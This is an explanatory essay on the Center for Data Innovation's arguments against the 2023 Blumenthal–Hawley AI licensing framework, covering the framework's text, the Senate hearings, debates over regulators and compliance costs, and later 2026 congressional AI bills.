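# The Center for Data Innovation's case against the Blumenthal–Hawley AI licensing framework of 2023

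## What did the Blumenthal–Hawley framework propose?

In September 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, published an outline for a federal law on artificial intelligence, titled the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. Its first item was a licensing regime. Companies that build the most capable AI models, or that build AI for risky uses, would need a license from an independent oversight body, which could attach conditions to it. The United States already licenses nuclear power plants in a similar way.

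AI companies were divided on the idea, and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, opposed AI licensing. Two worries come up in arguments against licensing in almost any industry. A licence takes money and time to get, so it can act as an entry barrier, a cost or rule that makes it harder for new companies to compete with established ones, or incumbents. And an agency that deals every day with the companies it oversees may end up serving them instead of the public, which critics call regulatory capture.

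### The senators and the think tank

Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Hawley was its ranking member, the minority party's senior senator on the subcommittee.

The Center for Data Innovation belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a nonprofit that Robert Atkinson founded in 2006 to promote policies that speed up innovation. Daniel Castro joined ITIF in 2007 and later founded the Center. In 2023 he was the Center's director and a vice president of ITIF. He succeeded Atkinson as ITIF's president on 4 May 2026 (ITIF, 2026).

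ITIF takes money from corporations, charitable foundations and individuals. Its donor page, *Our Supporters*, names contributors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. In July 2026 they included Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with drug makers, telecoms companies and a few family foundations. The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* lists a 24-month general-support grant of $100,000, made in November 2020. *Congress Is Falling Behind on AI*, a May 2023 press article that ITIF reposted, called the organisation "industry-funded".

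That is relevant when ITIF staff write about rules for the technology industry, but it doesn't help much in judging this dispute. The donor list gives no amounts, and because it dates from 2026, it doesn't show who donated in 2023. At least one company on it did have a stake in the question. Google, Alphabet's subsidiary, had already argued against a new AI oversight office when the senators published their framework.

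### An outline, with two dates

The framework is about 500 words long. It has no definitions, schedule of penalties or budget, and Congress could not have enacted it as written. Senator Blumenthal's office presented it in *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023) as a set of principles for "upcoming legislative efforts". Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a blog of the law firm Covington.

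Sources differ by a day on when the framework appeared. AGORA's policy database entry, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), and Akin Gump's law firm tracker, *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), give the date as 7 September. Inside Privacy gives 8 September. Kang interviewed both senators for the New York Times on Thursday 7 September and wrote in *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws* (2023) that they "plan to announce" a framework, so the document probably dates from the 7th and the public announcement from the 8th.

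The text, which Senator Blumenthal's office published, has five parts:

- **Licensing.** An independent oversight body would register, license and audit certain AI developers.
- **Legal accountability.** The oversight body could act against AI companies, and injured people could sue them, over breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms, with no shelter under Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.
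- **National security.** Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries.
- **Transparency.** Developers would disclose essential facts about a model's training data, accuracy, limits and safety, users would learn when they were dealing with an AI, and the oversight body would keep a public database of models and incidents.
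- **Consumers and children.** Companies that use AI for consequential decisions would have to tell the people affected and offer them a human review, and generative AI for children would face strict limits.

### The licensing paragraph, step by step

The entire licensing proposal that critics and supporters later argued over is one paragraph of five sentences, about 120 words long.

The licensing requirement covers companies that develop either "sophisticated general-purpose" models, which can be used for many tasks, or models for use in high-risk situations. The senators give GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as an example of a general-purpose model, and facial recognition as an example of a high-risk use. A small firm that sells face-matching software to police forces would presumably need a license, even if its model were modest.

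A company in either group must register with the oversight body and supply information about its models. The senators did not list what information. It must also maintain four programmes, whose names they gave without further detail:

- risk management, which in ordinary usage means finding dangers and reducing them;
- testing before deployment;
- data governance, or control over the data that goes into a model;
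- reporting of adverse incidents, when something has gone wrong.

These are ongoing duties of the company. The paragraph does not require any model to reach a particular score, so a developer could in principle satisfy the condition by running a testing programme, whatever the tests found. A statute would almost certainly have had to rule this out.

The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses". Read literally, that means applicants, and the senators did not mention audits of companies that already hold a licence. The body would cooperate with other enforcers, but the senators proposed only "considering" whether to let state attorneys general, an office both men had held, enforce the same rules alongside it. It would also track the technology and its economic effects, including on employment. Its staff would work under strong conflict-of-interest rules to guard against capture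 and the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it regulates.

### Where the idea came from

Kang reported that the senators drew their proposals from two hearings earlier in 2023. Licensing came up at the first, on 16 May, where three witnesses testified: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI systems; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Hendrix (2023) published the hearing's exchanges at length in *Transcript*.

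In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for the "development and release" of models above some threshold of capability. Senator Lindsey Graham then compared AI to nuclear power, saying that nobody can build a reactor without a licence from a commission, which also governs how it is built. Altman agreed that AI tools should require a licence too, and that the agency should be able to revoke it.

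Marcus took the Food and Drug Administration as his model. To get a licence, a developer would have to make a safety case, arguing that its product's benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would review it. Montgomery disagreed, as IBM wanted "precision regulation", with rules for particular uses of AI. She did not think a new agency was necessary, but when Graham pressed her on licences, she accepted that some tools might need them. The senators proposed an American regulator, although the Associated Press reported in *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* (2023) that Altman and Marcus would have preferred an international one.

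Hawley was the member most openly doubtful about agencies. He told the witnesses that agencies usually end up captured by the interests they are supposed to regulate, and asked why Congress should not just let injured people sue. The September framework includes both an agency and a right to sue.

Four months before the framework came out, the two witnesses who backed licensing also warned about how it could go wrong. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of an agency, Altman warned against a burden that a company like his could handle and a smaller one could not. He also feared that slowing American industry would let China or another country move ahead. Marcus warned of regulatory capture and of rules so heavy that "only the big players can do it".

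### What the senators left open

The framework's paragraph on licensing uses both "register" and "licenses" to describe what a company must do. Registering only requires a company to tell an authority what it makes, while needing a licence means waiting for approval that may be refused. Most of the evidence suggests that companies would need approval, since the paragraph's heading refers to a licensing regime, the four programmes are conditions, and Blumenthal put "License requirements" first when he listed the framework's principles in the announcement. But the senators never wrote that a company without a licence may not proceed, which would have settled the question. Akin Gump's summary of the plan for clients mentioned only a duty to register.

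Nor did they say how sophisticated is sophisticated. In May Altman had offered Senator Jon Ossoff two ways to draw the line. The easiest was an amount of compute, the computation that goes into a model, with a threshold that regulators would adjust as algorithms improved. He preferred a list of capabilities, which he thought harder to write but more accurate, and gave as examples a model that can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He wanted lighter treatment for start-ups, researchers and open-source projects below the line. The senators adopted neither method and wrote no exemption. They named GPT-4, and on one reading that took them further than Altman had gone, because he had told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for the far more powerful systems to come and not for what models could do at the time. (His reply to Graham had been less guarded.)

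The term "high-risk" has the same problem. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was broadly receptive to the framework but pointed out that licensing AI developers first requires defining the safety, responsibility and harm at issue. Tying a developer's duties to how a model is used is also difficult, because the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a customer is using it to screen tenants or patients.

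The largest gap is that the framework does not say whether a company needs a licence to train a model or only to release one. If the licence is for training, a company must apply before anyone knows what the model can do, even if it never releases anything. If the licence is only for release, the company can experiment freely and apply once it has a product. The framework applies to companies "developing" models, which suggests the first reading, but the only testing it requires comes before deployment, which suggests the second. The May witnesses did not resolve the question either. Altman's phrase covered both stages, and Marcus cared mainly about deployment to something like a hundred million people without outside review.

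On 9 September, WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) took the stricter view, describing a plan to "restrict work on language models like OpenAI's GPT-4" to licensed companies. That is a fair reading of "developing", and it is consistent with Blumenthal's remarks at a hearing on 12 September. In *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, he spoke of licensing companies engaged in "high-risk AI development". It is still an interpretation, and the WIRED article also went beyond the framework's text on other points. It said an independent third party would audit the models, whereas the framework gives audits to the oversight body. It also said companies would disclose training data to the public, whereas the framework mentions users, the companies that deploy a system and, for evaluation, independent researchers.

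The framework also leaves unclear whether a licence would cover a company or a single model. The conditions apply to developers, which suggests one licence for everything a company builds, but the registration requirement applies to models, which could mean a new application for each. For a company that updates its products every few months, this might matter more than the conditions themselves.

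Anna Lenhart, a doctoral candidate at the University of Maryland who had led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, told WIRED that she welcomed the outline but could not see how one body would have the expertise to oversee AI in self-driving cars, health care and housing. Many of those fields already have their own sector regulators, which also oversee the AI used there. The senators wanted the new body to cooperate with other enforcers but did not say who would prevail if they disagreed.

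The two senators later took a position on timing in a different bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of advanced AI would send information to the Department of Energy and could not deploy new models until they had met its requirements, according to *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, a statement from ARI, an advocacy group that supports the bill. This is weak evidence of what the senators had in mind in 2023. They were still trying to pass a law in September 2026, when Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

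## What did Castro and the Center object to?

The Center for Data Innovation argued against AI licensing in May 2023, four months before the Blumenthal–Hawley framework came out. It was responding to the Senate hearing of 16 May, at which Altman and Marcus had backed licences. Castro does not appear to have commented publicly on the framework itself, and the Center listed no publication about it that September. Because the Center's arguments predate the framework, some fit it better than others.

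### The record from May to November 2023

On the day of the hearing, Castro wrote on Twitter, "A one-size-fits-all regulator makes no sense" (Washington Examiner, 2023). He argued that AI in health care differs from AI in transport and that a general AI regulator would not understand the intricacies of different industries. He began with the word "First", so he presumably had other objections, but the Examiner quoted only this one.

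The same day, in the press article that ITIF reposted, he argued that Congress should be more "hands off" towards AI, like Britain and India, because nobody yet knew where the problems would be or which of them self-regulation, the market and social norms would solve. That is an argument against almost any new AI law in 2023, including licensing, and it gets weaker as people learn more about the technology.

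Hodan Omaar, a senior policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, made the fullest case in a statement the Center also issued on 16 May. She called the senators' main idea, a national AI regulator that would license companies that make AI, "seriously flawed". She argued that no single agency could know enough about every industry, and that the United States had managed the rise of the Internet without an Internet agency or Internet licences.

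On 21 July Castro and Omaar put out a statement on the voluntary safety commitments the White House had just obtained from leading AI companies. According to the statement's title, starting with private-sector commitments would help the country "strike the right balance" on AI risks.

On 12 September Omaar gave written testimony to a Senate Commerce subcommittee, which met the same afternoon as Blumenthal and Hawley's hearing, but mentioned neither licensing nor the framework. That may be simply because the subcommittee's hearing was about transparency for consumers, though others used it to attack licensing. In the hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Senator Ted Cruz listed licensing regimes among proposals he thought "extremely onerous", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned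 against "burdensome licensing mandates".

She did oppose two things the senators wanted, though she didn't connect them to the framework. One was a duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, which she thought could defeat the purpose of some products. The other was singling out high-risk decisions made with AI. She argued that if a decision could seriously harm someone, it shouldn't matter whether a person or an algorithm made it.

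A day later the Center published ITIF's *A Global Declaration on Free and Open AI*, under Castro's name and with 21 organisations as signatories. One principle was that governments "should not restrict building and sharing AI models and training data". Requiring companies to get permission to develop a model would clearly breach that principle. But the declaration is a general appeal to democratic countries, mainly about Chinese controls on AI speech, and does not mention licences or the American proposal.

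The last item is Castro's 8 November briefing, *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum on "Privacy and Liability"*. He wanted the law to hold the companies that deploy AI systems, not the developers of the underlying models, responsible for harm. He did not discuss licensing.

None of these statements includes the argument that licensing entrenches incumbents. Other critics made that argument on the day of the May hearing, and people often attribute it to opponents of licensing in general. The Center came closest to it in March 2024, in *Comments to NTIA on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a submission to a Commerce Department agency. Castro warned there that restrictions on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would "reduce competition". Restricting publication of a model is a different policy from licensing its developer, although a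 strict licensing regime could have the same effect.

### One regulator for many fields

Omaar's main argument was that one agency for all AI would be as ill-advised as one agency for all human decisions, because harm means different things in different industries. In consumer finance, a regulator might ask whether a model unlawfully turns down certain applicants. In health care, it might ask how many tumours a diagnostic tool misses and how many false alarms doctors can tolerate. People who can answer one of these questions usually can't answer the other, which is why the United States has separate regulators for separate sectors.

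The premise about harm is hard to dispute. Victoria Espinel, head of the software trade association BSA, expressed a similar view in her written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee. She listed agencies, from the Food and Drug Administration to the highway safety regulator, that each bring expertise in their own field.

But the senators did not propose a regulator for all AI. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require licenses of certain developers, and a shop's recommendation engine or a factory's scheduling software would most likely fall outside it. Omaar's broader reading is understandable, since she was responding to a hearing at which nobody had settled the scope, but her conclusion needs some revision before it applies to the framework.

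General-purpose models are a harder problem for her argument because they belong to no sector. The same model may draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions. Each sector regulator would look only at uses in its own field, and a banking supervisor has no reason to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, so no regulator would be responsible for some dangers. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that backed the senators, listed licences for "advanced general-purpose AI models like GPT-4" first among the parts of the plan it supported.

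In his November briefing, Castro pointed out that one language model may underlie both a customer service chatbot and a health care application. Its developer is badly placed to foresee what could go wrong in each, and the company running the application knows more. He is right about misuse and about models used for tasks they don't suit, because those dangers depend on the setting. His argument is much less convincing about dangers that come from the model's own abilities. A hospital that rents a model cannot easily find out whether it is able to plan a cyberattack, and could not retrain it if it were. The two sides were largely talking about different harms, and each picked the regulator that suited the harms it had in mind.

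The comparison with human decisions has a related weakness. A few companies make the general-purpose models that thousands of other businesses build on, but no company makes human judgement. The United States also licenses many people whose decisions can do serious damage, such as doctors and pilots, but it does so profession by profession, which is closer to Omaar's approach than to the senators'.

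Her argument is strongest against the other half of the licensing requirement, which covers models for high-risk uses. Here the oversight body really would have to judge whatever uses Congress counted as high-risk, which might include face recognition in policing, tenant screening and medical diagnosis. Anna Lenhart shared the doubt, and her view carries some weight because she had welcomed the framework and wanted the senators to succeed. She told WIRED that this was where she got "a bit stuck on the licensing regime idea".

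A defender could reply that the four programmes a developer must run, such as testing and incident reporting, are mostly procedural, and that the licensing body could borrow expertise from the other enforcers it is supposed to cooperate with. This helps a little, but an examiner who doesn't know which errors matter in cancer screening can check only that a testing programme exists, not whether it tests the right things.

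Some experts were more open to a new agency than the Center was. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, said its executive director had told the House Science Committee in June 2023 that the country "may need to create" a new agency or organisation to check how AI is used and to license AI software. The endorsement was tentative and came without an explanation of how the agency would get its expertise. A Brookings commentary, *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), rejected licensing as impractical and anti-competitive but called for a dedicated regulator to write and enforce standards for AI.

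Omaar combined an objection to a single regulator with an objection to licensing, and the Brookings position helps separate them. Her point about knowledge supports only the first, since a sector regulator with all the right knowledge could also issue licences, as the Food and Drug Administration does when it approves a medicine. She needed her second argument to make a case against licensing itself.

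The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an existing agency that protects consumers across most of the economy, also doesn't fit her picture. Its chair at the time, Lina Khan, had written that AI tools "are not exempt from existing rules", as the Washington Examiner noted. If existing regulators were to handle AI, the FTC would be one of the first candidates. But when it tried, the Center's analysts objected, publishing commentaries in August and September 2023 titled *The FTC Should Avoid Unduly Restricting the US AI Industry* and *The FTC Should Not Treat OpenAI Like Public Enemy No. 1*. Preferring existing agencies is consistent with disliking what one of them does, but the commentaries suggest that the choice of regulator was only part of the Center's concern.

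### The Internet without licences

Omaar wrote that as the Internet grew, the United States did not set up a federal agency to regulate all online activity and license Internet companies before they could sell their services. Existing regulators adapted to the new risks. This is accurate, and it shows that a technology can spread through a whole economy without a licensing regime. Cruz made a similar argument in September, describing Europe's early regulation of the Internet as a mistake that Washington was about to copy.

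Blumenthal drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. At the May hearing he said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media", and he named predators, toxic content and the exploitation of children as results. He wanted to act on AI before the risks became real. The two sides agreed about what Congress had done, but the Center judged the results mainly by economic growth and Blumenthal mainly by harm to users.

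The Center's own requests give Blumenthal some support on that question. Omaar asked for a national privacy framework. In November Castro asked for a comprehensive privacy law and a single national rule for reporting data breaches, citing nearly 1,800 American breaches in the previous year. Some three decades into the Internet age, regulators had not solved these problems by adapting. Licences for web companies probably would not have solved them either.

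The two licences being compared also differ in scale. Omaar described one that every Internet company would have needed, even the smallest online shop. The framework's general-purpose category might have covered a handful of developers in 2023, though the high-risk category could have been much larger.

Supporters of checks before release also use analogies. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public and should do the same with its most powerful AI models. But these examples don't all support the same rule. A new medicine needs government approval, while American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards.

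Each of these comparisons works only if AI shares the feature that led to the other technology's rules. Medicines need approval because a bad one can kill people who had no way to judge it, and most websites cannot do that. In 2023, GPT-4 was arguably closer to a website than to a medicine. But the Internet comparison weakens as models become able to do more damage, and it could not settle the matter for the senators because they were writing a law for future models as well as GPT-4.

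### What the Center wanted instead

The Center supported some regulation. In March 2023 it had published ten principles for AI rules, which *Center for Data Innovation Outlines 10 Principles for AI Regulation* (Curry, 2023) described as a way to regulate while encouraging innovation. In her May statement, Omaar called on Congress to pass bills on algorithmic accountability, create the national privacy framework, give federal regulators more technical expertise, and have agencies write AI strategies for their own sectors.

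Algorithmic accountability would achieve most of what a licence is meant to achieve. Under this approach, which Omaar explained in her September testimony, a company that uses an algorithm should have controls that let it verify that the system works as intended, and find and correct harmful results. If the algorithm hurts someone, a regulator asks whether the company meant harm or was negligent, and whether it had made a responsible effort to limit the damage. The penalty depends on the answers, from little or nothing for a harmless accident to severe punishment for deliberate harm.

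Under this system, a company with a good product can start selling it without permission, and the regulator steps in afterwards, judging an actual case rather than a forecast. That seems reasonable for a faulty loan decision, which somebody can trace and compensate. It is a poor fit for the accidents that worried Altman and Marcus, such as help with a biological weapon, because a penalty would come too late. And because the duty falls on the company using the algorithm, the developer of a general-purpose model might have no duty unless it also ran the product.

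The Center and the senators took nearly opposite positions on liability. The framework would have let injured people sue AI companies and made clear that Section 230, which shields websites from liability, does not apply to AI. Castro wanted Congress to amend Section 230 to protect content that an AI system generates automatically from information supplied by others. Otherwise, he argued, a search engine that used AI to summarise its results would face lawsuits that an ordinary search engine does not.

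Castro and the senators were closer on facial recognition, which the senators had given as an example of a high-risk use. Castro proposed that federal agencies set performance standards, including error rates by age, race and sex, for any system bought with federal money. A developer that failed to meet them would lose government customers but could still sell to everyone else.

By 2026, critics were unhappy, for different reasons, with the voluntary approach that Castro and Omaar had welcomed in July 2023. Sexton pointed out that checks on new models were still optional, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests them, had a budget of $15 million, too little for systematic testing. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argued that the administration's newest framework for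 frontier models, the most capable ones, was "voluntary" in name only. If so, companies got something like a licensing regime anyway, without a statute to define or limit it.

### The Great American AI Act and the Center's position in 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft law for comment (Office of Representative Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would have CAISI license private auditors, called "independent verification organizations", rather than developers. Every large frontier developer would have to retain at least one of these auditors, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). The auditors would continually assess whether the developer's safety measures reduce catastrophic risks to an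 acceptable level. Those risks include cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over the AI. The sponsors preferred private auditors because they expected them to be more agile than a federal regulator.

The Center responded the next day with a statement titled *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance but Must Get the Details Right* (2026). The statement called the bill's core architecture "a step in the right direction", according to ITIF's note on the Tech Times article *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Center asked for a sharper system for holding the verifiers accountable and a computing power threshold that could change over time.

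In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado explained the problem with a fixed computing threshold. California's law and the House draft both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. No model on the market had exceeded that threshold when the Biden administration introduced it in 2023. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a rule meant for a few systems would cover hundreds. Better training methods also let developers build equally capable models that stay below it. Maldonado wanted Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it up to date. Altman had also preferred a standard based on capabilities to one based on computing power in 2023.

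This is a real change from May 2023, when Omaar argued that the country needed no new AI regulator because the necessary knowledge was in the individual sectors. Three years later the Center accepted that a small number of general-purpose models warrant "exceptional regulation" whatever sector they are used in, and that one federal body should decide which models those are. If CAISI makes that decision and licenses the verifiers, it will do a good part of the job that the senators had in mind for their oversight body, though the Center could say that CAISI isn't a new regulator because it already exists.

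Some of the Center's goodwill toward the House draft may also have come from the draft's three-year freeze on state AI rules. In *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy* (2026), a March statement, Castro had called for a light-touch national framework that would override burdensome state AI laws. Wanting to avoid fifty sets of state rules would give the Center a reason to accept federal rules it would otherwise find too strict.

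The Center still opposes requiring developers to get permission. In May 2026 the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model led to new calls in Washington for government review before release. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), Castro called the cybersecurity worries legitimate but government approval "the wrong response". This is his most direct statement on anything like a licence, and it addresses the version of the senators' idea in which a company may build any model but needs approval before releasing it.

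Castro's reasoning about uncertainty later changed. In 2023 he had treated ignorance about AI as a reason for Congress to stay out of the way. In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, published in September 2026, he wrote that potentially catastrophic risks justify research "precisely because uncertainty remains". He wanted governments and companies to test models for dangerous capabilities and get better at containing them. He was still sceptical of the most extreme fears, and saw no empirical basis for estimating the chance that AI will exterminate humanity.

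By then the House sponsors had narrowed their plan. On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as drawn from the June draft. The bill would place more duties on larger developers, Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Large developers would need a yearly independent audit, and only "very large" ones would need continuing assessment by licensed verifiers, according to a summary on the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

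In his most recent article on the subject, *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 16 November 2026), Castro warned against an alliance of left-wing and right-wing populists that would bring pauses in AI development and "expansive regulations" on matters including model safety. He also asked Congress to support the federal AI standards centre and spend more on safety research.

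## Would licensing slow innovation and shut out smaller companies?

Other opponents of licensing argued that a licence would protect the biggest AI companies from competition, an argument the Center made little use of. Applicants have to write a risk management plan, run tests, keep records and answer the regulator's questions, and a company of twenty people has to do most of the same work as a company of twenty thousand. An applicant may also earn nothing from the product while it waits for the licence. A large company can spread the expense over billions of dollars in sales and keep selling its older products during the wait. A small one may decide not to enter the market, or to stay just small enough to avoid the rule.

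Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, made an early version of this argument in *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI*, published in the week of the May 2023 hearing. It argued that Altman could easily favour licences because OpenAI already had billions in backing, while a start-up with a better product would have a reason to stop growing before the costs began.

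Jennifer Huddleston, a technology researcher at the Cato Institute, criticized the senators' plan in Reason's *Harsh AI Regulation From Congress Imperils Innovation* (2023). She expected some start-ups to sell themselves to a larger company rather than deal with the rules, an odd result for politicians who complain about concentration in the technology industry. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, a smaller company that makes image generators, told Axios that he was hesitant about "a license or a line in the sand" that would let a handful of firms continue advanced research and keep nearly everyone else out. Brooks had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was also describing his own company's position.

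### Waiting for approval

Licensing delays are a separate objection because they could hold back large companies too. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (June 2023), Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson pointed out that companies update AI systems weekly or even daily. If an official had to sign off an audit each time, many audits would be obsolete before anyone finished them. In a 12 September letter printed by the Senate Commerce Committee, Thierer warned that AI innovation "would likely grind to a halt" under such delays. He added that each formal approval gives opponents of AI another chance to block it.

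Thierer was writing there mainly about compulsory audits and impact assessments. His point applies to licences mainly if each model needs its own, and the senators did not say whether it would. If so, someone would have to decide how big a change makes a new model.

Critics of licensing often use medicine to show the harm delay can do. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, the 2026 sequel to *The Problem with AI Licensing*, uses the heart drug propranolol as its example. The Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Those estimates leave out the harm that delay can prevent. The agency held back thalidomide in the early 1960s, which spared most American families the birth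 defects the drug caused elsewhere.

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) revived the argument that licensing creates a barrier to entry. It responded to a proposal inside the Trump administration to release advanced models only once they had been "proven safe". Lyons added that licensed companies would have to standardise their products to meet the requirements, leaving them fewer ways to compete. He also noted that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public without any government order. That example supports self-policing, but self-policing depends on every developer with a dangerous model making the same choice. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the executive order that followed called for a voluntary testing programme under the National Security Agency.

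### What would it cost?

An invented example shows how the entry barrier works. Suppose that getting a licence costs $5 million, whatever the size of the company.

| Illustrative company | Annual revenue | Cost of licence | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, needs a licence | $10 million | $5 million | 50% |
| Large, needs a licence | $10 billion | $5 million | 0.05% |
| Small, below the threshold | $10 million | $0 | 0% |

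Relative to revenue, the burden on the small company that needs a licence is a thousand times heavier than on the large one. But the small company below the threshold has an advantage over both, at least until it grows. Crossing the threshold then costs it $5 million, so it should expand only if it expects to earn more than that from doing so. Americans for Prosperity described this effect.

It is less clear whether many companies would be in the first row. Training a model of GPT-4's class is already expensive. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". A $5 million licence would add about 17% to the cost of a $30 million training run, which probably wouldn't stop a company that could raise the $30 million. A small company selling face-matching software would be much worse off, since it would need a licence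 even though it never pays for a giant training run.

The $5 million figure is made up, and real estimates are harder to find. The Center published a well-known one when the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He added in the press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, that a small business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits.

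Mueller had taken his inputs from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two partners had written for the European Commission. CEPS's researchers had estimated compliance costs at 17% of what a company invests in an AI system. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), they complained that Mueller had apparently applied the 17% to all AI investment in Europe. The main duties fell only on high-risk systems, which they assumed to be 10% of the total. Even for those, the full 17% applied only to a company that was not already doing any of the required work.

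Mueller stood by his estimate, telling Tech Monitor that the 10% was arbitrary and that the sectors on the high-risk list made up as much as 35% of the economy. CEPS had already objected to counting whole sectors. In education, for example, the draft covered systems that assess students or decide who gets in, not every piece of software in a school. As a rough calculation, if AI spending is spread evenly, 10% coverage would reduce the €31 billion to about €3 billion, and Mueller's 35% would reduce it to about €11 billion. Mueller told an interviewer that the debate rests on "what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk" (ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021)).

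His figure for a single company holds up better. CEPS put the cost of a new quality management system, the internal procedures the law requires, at between €193,000 and €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. Mueller seems to have added the top of the range to one year's maintenance. The Commission told Tech Monitor that a bill of €400,000 would be "truly exceptional", since most of the companies concerned already had such systems. Mueller gave the good answer that this proved his point about incumbents, because the companies still facing the full bill would be the new ones. CEPS's set-up cost is 2% to 3% of a year's revenue for a company with €10 million in sales, and about 0.003% at most for one with €10 billion. The cost falls much more heavily on the small company, but it is far below the 50% in the invented example.

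These were all forecasts based on a draft. Years later, the Irish Department of Enterprise's *AI Act*, a test of how the final law might affect small firms, still began its discussion with the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. Opponents of licensing in 2023 also cited Europe's wider record. Americans for Prosperity recalled Senator Ossoff's remark that reviews of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, were mixed, and Huddleston observed that hardly any of the largest internet companies are European. Neither observation is much evidence of compliance costs. Europe had few large internet companies well before the GDPR took effect in 2018.

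### Who would need a licence?

Hawley had answered the small-company objection before he and Blumenthal published their framework. He told Axios he had in mind "more of a disclosure regiment" with some guardrails, and did not want a "hugely onerous" system that only large companies could manage. He thought such a system would be self-defeating, because he already feared that AI would transfer power to the biggest corporations. Blumenthal said there was a way to let companies with fewer resources comply, but didn't say what it was.

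Hawley's remark is good evidence of what he intended, but it gave small companies nothing to rely on, because the framework has no exemption for them. Its four compliance programmes also go well beyond disclosure, and even disclosure costs companies money. *AI Regulation*, an essay on the practical problems of the main regulatory proposals, explains that disclosure rules are cheap for the regulator because the company collects and produces the information.

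Two groups that backed the senators gave a more developed reply. Encode Justice, a youth movement, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, sent congressional leaders an open letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. It asked for a tiered licensing regime, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. American rules for medical devices already work roughly this way, as *AI Regulation* describes. Every manufacturer registers and reports serious incidents. The simplest devices otherwise face only general controls, while riskier ones may need approval and a manufacturing inspection before they go on sale.

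Tiers would answer much of the objection if the bottom tier were cheap. In the example, a small company might pay $50,000 instead of $5 million. But the letter gives no thresholds and doesn't describe the lower tiers, and its requirements at the top are stricter than the senators'. A developer of an advanced system would have to show that it was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The regime would also still cover high-risk uses of narrower AI, and those uses are where small companies are most likely to be subject to it.

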